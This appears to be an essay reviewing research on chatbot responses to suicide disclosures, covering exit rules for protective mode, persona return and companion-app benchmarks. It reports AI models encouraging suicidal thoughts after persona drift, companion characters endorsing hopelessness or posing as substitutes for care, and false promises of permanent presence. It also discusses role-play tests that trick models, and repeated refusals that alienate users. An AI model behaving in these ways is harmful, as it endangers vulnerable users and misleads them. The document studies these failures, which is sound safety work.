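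*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's output for unsafe text using one fixed threshold. Under its formula, once a signal crosses the threshold, the alarm stays on at every later step. That is sensible when the alarm stops the reply or calls in a human reviewer, but if a chatbot used the same rule to decide when to leave protective mode, the user would stay in that mode for the rest of the conversation.

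Min and colleagues come closer to using separate thresholds in their rules for scoring simulations. A simulated user needed two turns of evidence to count as further along in recovery, but one acute turn moved them back. A change of topic did not count as evidence. The researchers used these rules to judge an assistant's advice after the fact, but a company could build the same asymmetry into a live system.

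A check-in is the only rule under which the chatbot seeks new evidence instead of waiting for it. Its value depends on how often people in danger say they are fine. Suppose 78% of them do, like the patients in the hospital review described earlier, and 95% of other users do. Then that answer lowers the estimated risk only from 80% to 77%, while an answer that the thoughts are still there raises it to 95%. The question is well worth asking, mainly because it identifies users who say they are not fine, but "I'm fine" is not enough reason to return to the ordinary persona.

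### How long to stay cautious

Someone could reasonably want a chatbot never to leave protective mode completely, because a missed relapse can lead to a death, while an unnecessary question causes only brief irritation. The raised risk also lasts for months, and calm messages barely reduce it.

But the irritation grows when the same question follows every answer. Caution can also make the chatbot seem distant, as the study by Judd and colleagues suggested. A user who has typed "I'm fine" after fifteen answers about castles will probably type it after the sixteenth whether or not it is true, so the reply no longer helps distinguish people at risk from anyone else. A chatbot that is already as careful as it can be also has nothing left to change when a new warning sign appears.

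One view is that the chatbot should return to normal as soon as the user asks to talk about something else. This respects the request, and a conversation about castles, for example, may be how the user is getting through the evening. Most crises also pass within a few hours. The chatbot would rely on noticing the next sign of danger, as it noticed the first.

The chatbot may well miss a relapse. Sword Health's layer missed many risky turns, and four of the six models in the Oxford study rarely responded adequately to scattered cues. Detection will probably improve, and the two Claude models already do much better. But even a perfect detector would find no sign of danger if a user at risk asked only about drawbridges, and a chatbot that had quickly returned to normal would no longer be looking for one.

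The chatbot can avoid much of this by relaxing its precautions one at a time. It could stop bringing up safety unprompted once the user has changed the subject and answered a question about how they are. It could keep the lower alarm threshold for much longer, which wouldn't affect a user who only wants to know about moats. We can estimate how long from the earlier arithmetic. If the chatbot asks a question whenever the risk is above 10%, and the request about the dog multiplies the odds by ten, then the chatbot should ask about the request as long as the user's background risk is above about 1%. For some users that could be many months after the disclosure, and they would notice only that the chatbot asked why the dog needed a new home.

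One objection to gradual relaxation is that it assumes the risk declines, when for some people it stalls or gets worse. A system can address this by relaxing slowly and returning to full protective mode after a single acute sign. The objection that the rates are guesses is harder to answer. Without data on chatbot users, a company could describe almost any fading of caution as gradual relaxation, even when a trained model becomes less cautious by accident as the conversation moves on. A company that chooses a rate can at least write it down, measure its effects and change it.

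No published study appears to have compared one exit rule with another, or with having none. Nepal and colleagues varied the chatbot and the severity of the disclosure, and Areias and colleagues switched their whole safety layer on or off. A direct test would keep the model and the conversations the same and change only the rule. Some simulated users would relapse after ten minutes, an hour or a day, and show it only through a request like the one about the dog. Others would make the same request because of a new landlord. Researchers could then count the relapses each rule missed and the unnecessary questions it caused. They would need real users to find out whether the rule people experienced affects their willingness to disclose a second crisis.

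## Returning to the ordinary persona

After a chatbot relaxes its caution, it still has to choose a voice for its next reply. In the example, the user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined the helpline and typed "Can we talk about something else?" The chatbot can answer in its earlier voice, in the impersonal tone of a public notice, or somewhere in between. Users tend to take such changes of voice personally. In companion apps, where customers pay for the persona, returning to it may not be safe.

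### How an intervention changes the voice

During a safety intervention, a chatbot can stop joking, become more formal and add a stock phrase about professional help, all at once. A named character may also start calling itself an AI. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how users experience this. They surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They focused on refusals, using the term broadly enough to include replies that steer the user towards another topic or a doctor.

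One user felt shame when the chatbot declined to continue, and another said, "I felt like I was losing a friend." A man felt infantilized when the chatbot told him to see a doctor, since he already knew he could. A referral to the 988 line was little help to a woman who feared that calling it might bring the police to her door. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that hotline messages interrupt people who are only describing their past and make them angrier.

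The same woman had come to prefer blunt refusals to gentle ones because blunt ones are easy to recognise. A gentle refusal, she said, hides boilerplate inside an otherwise normal reply and "pollutes the voice" that is supposed to support her. This is one person's view, but it suggests that a chatbot should say openly when it is being more careful than usual. She also proposed a "listening mode", roughly a labelled version of protective mode, in which the chatbot would warn that it won't answer in its usual voice but invite the user to keep talking.

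Users also took refusals as a judgment on whether they had done something wrong. The woman liked a message in which the companion app Replika apologised that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. Blaming the software is kind, but it is untrue if the real reason is a company rule. Another user suggested that the chatbot say it is an AI and might make mistakes, which is just as kind and also accurate.

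A therapist whom Tang and colleagues interviewed said that when she has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, clients often get upset and say they won't tell her anything again. She then works to repair the relationship, and she doubted that an AI could do the same. A chatbot can at least start by admitting, in one sentence, that its last few replies sounded scripted.

The study shows how an intervention can hurt but doesn't measure how often this happens. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal, and the scenarios that participants rated came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Even so, users and professionals rated refusals close to neutral on average, at 3.64 and 4.07 respectively on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

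### Three replies to "Can we talk about something else?"

The simplest reply returns fully to the ordinary persona: "Sure! What would you like to talk about?" This respects the user's request, and it would be fine if they had mentioned a dark period from ten years ago. But an hour after a disclosure, it leaves them to guess whether the chatbot took in what they said. Someone who already regrets bringing it up may conclude that they were right to regret it. Several models in the 17-chatbot audit came close to replying this way.

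A refusal to move on might read: "I can't talk about anything else until I know you're safe. Please call or text 988 now." If the user has said they intend to act tonight, some version of this reply is right, because the danger is immediate. The user in the example, however, has described thoughts without a plan and has already turned down the helpline. They can get past the reply by typing "I'm safe", whether or not it's true, or they can leave. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused.

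The chatbot could also change the subject while still showing a little care: "Of course. Thank you for telling me about those thoughts. You can come back to them whenever you like, and the helpline details are still above. I can't check on you later, so I hope there's someone you could talk to as well. For medieval history, would you like to start with castles, monks or kings?"

This is the best of the three for the user in the example. It acknowledges the disclosure, keeps help available and then does what the user asked. If the chatbot doesn't yet know whether the user is in immediate danger, it should ask before it talks about castles. The chatbot should give the full speech only once, because by the third repetition it would be the boilerplate that users complain about.

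The sentence about not being able to check on the user is there because chatbots tend to promise too much. In the audit, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it wasn't going anywhere, but a new chat may have no record of the conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues advise developers against promises of permanent presence, guaranteed confidentiality or exclusive understanding. In their survey, people who relied more on AI had chatbots that more often acted like a therapist (a correlation of 0.33), promised confidentiality (0.28) or encouraged them to keep talking (0.24). These modest correlations don't show that the promises caused the reliance, but the promises are false, which is reason enough to avoid them.

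After that, the chatbot can answer questions about castles as it ordinarily would, and it can be funny about drawbridges. Medieval history is full of violent deaths, though, and the chatbot can skip its usual jokes about them in this conversation.

### What users say they want

Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six replies to a suicide disclosure. The favourite acknowledged the user and then showed standard crisis resources. It ranked above showing the resources immediately, so people accepted the resources but wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the user first. They were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last. The people at highest risk had the weakest preference for crisis resources or being connected to a human.

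Participants also rated seven qualities they might want in a chatbot's replies. Honesty about uncertainty and limits came first, at 4.46 out of 5, followed by openness about privacy, practical guidance and respectful disagreement. Emotional warmth came last but still scored 3.99. This suggests that a chatbot returning to its ordinary persona does better to admit what it can't do than merely to be affectionate.

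These answers don't settle the design. People were imagining a crisis while filling in a survey, and Varadarajan and colleagues warn that the rankings do not predict what is safe or effective in a real one. The reluctance of those at highest risk could come from hard experience, such as an unwanted hospital stay, which would be a reason to offer different help. It could also be part of the crisis, in which someone who half wants to die does not want to be interrupted, and that would be a reason to persist. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

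A response that users like may also have little effect. Nearly everyone who had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support approved of it, yet people who got such suggestions more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, plausible range 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person, but this may be because chatbots suggest friends more often to people who have mentioned having some.

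Satisfaction is also a poor guide to harm. Participants who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as other participants, but more harm. Over half of all participants had experienced at least one seriously bad chatbot behaviour, such as normalising something harmful or discouraging them from talking to other people, as had 19 of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

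Users can also change their minds about an intervention. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He also lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow.

A company still can't ignore what users want, because a safeguard only works on people who stay in the conversation, and someone who finds it unbearable can open another app. Those preferences are good evidence about which wording people will tolerate, but much weaker evidence about when a chatbot should insist.

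### A bridge to other people

The survey by Ajmani and colleagues offers a way to continue care while respecting the user's reluctance. Of the 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, 60% reported taking a constructive step afterwards. About 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep, which can also be a good outcome when the crisis happens at night.

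None of them reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One participant got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". More than half of the sample had never tried a helpline, so this is better evidence of whether people will call than of whether calling helps.

Ajmani and colleagues conclude that people in this position are often not ready to act on a referral, and that a chatbot should help them get ready. The researchers call this a bridge conversation. The chatbot would help the user think of one person to contact and work out what to say, so that the helpline becomes one option among several. The researchers add that this may not suit someone who needs immediate help, and that the chatbot should watch for users who come to rely on it instead of other people.

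The 60% figure is probably too high for users in general. The researchers recruited through Mental Health America, a nonprofit whose readers are presumably more likely than most to seek help, and people who died in their crisis could not respond. Only four participants described turning to the chatbot while actively suicidal. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have called a friend anyway.

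A bridge conversation is hard to hold with someone who has just asked to change the subject, because starting one amounts to refusing to move on. The chatbot can mention other people once, as in the reply above, and wait for a better opening. The dog provides one if the user says they are going into hospital, because finding a friend to take it is what they asked for and also puts them in touch with somebody who will know where they are.

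### Drifting away from the default persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how fixed a chatbot's ordinary persona is. The researchers recorded the internal activity of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), represented as long lists of numbers, as the models played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and as they answered normally. The average difference in activity between answering normally and playing a character gave the researchers a direction, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default persona.

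They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their default when discussing code or writing but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved further and further from its default and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

This kind of drift is nearly the opposite of protective mode, which makes the model stiff and careful. The drifting model becomes more like a character and less like an assistant when the user most needs an assistant. A company might therefore do better to keep the model closer to its default during a crisis than to give it a new, especially caring personality.

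The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the model's default persona. Practical questions and requests for explanations kept the models near that default, while emotional disclosures moved them away. This may help explain why a change of subject works in so many chatbots as a rule for ending a safety intervention. A question about drawbridges, for example, brings back the ordinary manner almost by itself, whatever the user's state. If the user's distress then returns, the model may drift away from its default again.

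Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, in which software raises the model's activity along the axis to a set level whenever it falls below that level. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests that used role-play to trick the models, with no loss on four tests of ability. It also prevented the harmful turn in the Llama conversation. Capping requires access to the model's internals, so an app that rents its model from another company generally can't use it. The three models are also old by now. Distance from the default persona predicted harm only moderately (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), since angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant.

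A plain reminder may be enough to restore a chatbot's usual manner of speaking. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found that many lost their usual assistant manner. A single reminder largely restored it, while shortening the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably do so. Nobody seems to have tried this after a crisis, but it would give a company a deliberate way to end protective mode instead of waiting for the topic to change.

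### When the persona is the product

A general assistant can usually return to its default persona safely. Companion apps, however, sell friends, partners and other characters, and the character itself may endanger the user.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* gives the best comparison so far. It presents MIRROR-Eval, a test by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI. A language model played six people in suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns with the public versions of the chatbots. Half of the conversations involved suicidal thoughts and half involved an explicit plan. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for harmful behaviours, such as endorsing hopeless beliefs or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care.

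| Product | Harmful flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, bully character | 17.4 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 15.9 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, therapist character | 15.1 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

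Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, and general chatbots averaged 5.0. Much of the general chatbots' average came from Grok 4.3, and the other three averaged about 2.7. Grok did as badly as Replika, so the two kinds of product overlap.

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model. The friend was nearly as harmful as the bully, so a pleasant character evidently offers little protection. The therapist had the largest share of conversations with five or more flags, which is worrying because a user in crisis might well choose it for safety.

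Recognising the crisis did not ensure a safe reply either. Grok recognised it in 85% of conversations but still received at least five flags in 82.5%. The companion apps did a fair amount of nonjudgmental listening when users described suicidal thoughts, but referred them to crisis services far less often than the general chatbots did (5.4% against 82.9%). They also got worse when the danger was greater. The best friend character received 10.6 flags when users had suicidal thoughts and 21.2 when they had a plan, while GPT-5.5 improved from 3.0 to 1.3.

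One reply can receive several flags, so 15.1 flags do not mean 15 bad replies out of 20. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but a single model applied them. The simulated users stayed in crisis to the end, so the test shows how a companion's ordinary persona behaves during a crisis, not after one. The test is still relevant to the return, because a user who remains in danger will meet the same persona.

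Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, looked at the tone of such a persona. They set up Replika as a boyfriend or girlfriend and had simulated users with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder talk to it, in 1,674 exchanges. About 15% of Replika's replies were harmful, rising to over 60% in one set of eating disorder scenarios. Emotion-classification software labeled 40% of its replies as curious, 21% as caring and almost none as disapproving. A person can set a limit without sounding disapproving, so the emotion scores alone are weak evidence that Replika failed to set limits. Together with the harmful replies, they suggest a partner who shows interest in whatever the user says and rarely objects.

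### A guardrail for companions

An app could have a separate program check each of the companion's replies. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built one and trained it on companions' failures. They had ten models play companions while a simulated user pushed them towards harmful behaviour in 13 categories, including self-harm, manipulation and control. On average, 9.8% of single-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn conversations became unsafe. Among the seven-turn conversations that failed, 16% became unsafe at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, and only 16% at the sixth or seventh. Longer conversations gave the models more chances to fail, but the risk per reply did not keep rising.

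The researchers cut off each failed conversation right after its first harmful reply and labeled it "unsafe". They labeled the same conversation "safe" when it ended one reply earlier. CompanionGuard, a small model trained on these pairs, uses the conversation to classify the latest reply as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, identifies the category of harm.

CompanionGuard is good at identifying the type of harm. Its average score across all categories was 68 out of 100, compared with 37 for the best existing guardrail and 57 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the simpler task of judging whether a reply is safe, it was right 73.5% of the time, barely ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.0%. The published scores imply that it caught about 74% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones.

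If that error rate held in everyday use, the guardrail would interrupt more than a quarter of a companion's harmless replies. The rate should be lower in practice, because the safe examples in the test came from just before a failure and were unusually hard to judge. CompanionGuard only attaches a label, so someone still has to decide what the companion says instead, which Liao and colleagues did not test.

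### Whether the character should step out, stay or disappear

If a user discloses suicidal thoughts to a companion called Paul, Paul could step out of role and say that he is an AI and that this matters more than the story. The user then knows that the concern is serious and comes from outside the fiction. Stepping out of role is also the honest option, which matters a lot because survey participants rated honesty so highly. The drawback is the rupture that Tang and colleagues' interviewees described, since a user who confided in Paul suddenly hears from someone else.

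Paul could instead stay in role and give the help himself, as a friend would. The user keeps the relationship that made them willing to talk, and may listen to Paul when they would ignore a notice. One professional in the same interviews proposed deliberately using the relationship by having the chatbot ask later whom the user had called, because people dislike disappointing someone they care about. That might work, but it also deepens an attachment the user may need to loosen. The results from Replika and Character.AI also count against this option, although those characters lacked adequate safeguards and were not carefully designed to give help in role.

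The app could also suspend Paul and let a plain assistant take over. This gives the company the most control over what the user reads. It is the only sensible choice when the character is a bully, because nobody should receive crisis support from a character designed to insult them. But it is also the hardest option for users who are attached to the character.

Suspension can also go wrong technically. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined an agent that lost the system-level instructions for its character, Paul, but could still see the earlier conversation. After an ordinary greeting, the agent treated Paul as a third party and denied that it could communicate with the user through Discord, the chat service they were using. This would bewilder a person in crisis. An app that suspends a character has to tell the replacement who was speaking before and what to say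 when the user asks where the character has gone.

For most friendly characters, briefly stepping out of role seems the best compromise. Paul says plainly that he is an AI, responds to the disclosure, offers help and asks about people the user could contact. When the user wants to talk about something else, Paul can return with his name, warmth and interest in castles. He should leave out any parts of the role that could do harm, such as claims to be the only one who understands or pleas for the user to stay.

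A chatbot that was playing a therapist should not resume that role, because the user might mistake its reassurance for a clinical judgement. In the Singapore test, companion apps presented themselves as a substitute for professional care almost three times as often when the user had a suicide plan as when the user had only suicidal thoughts.

Even a well-planned return may not last. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tracked prompted characters over 100 turns and found that they drifted back towards the model's usual manner. Cold characters grew warmer and sarcastic ones milder, which would do no harm after a crisis. But an app that kept repeating the original character description to prevent this drift would also restore whatever was dangerous about the character, so the repeated description needs to be of the safer Paul.
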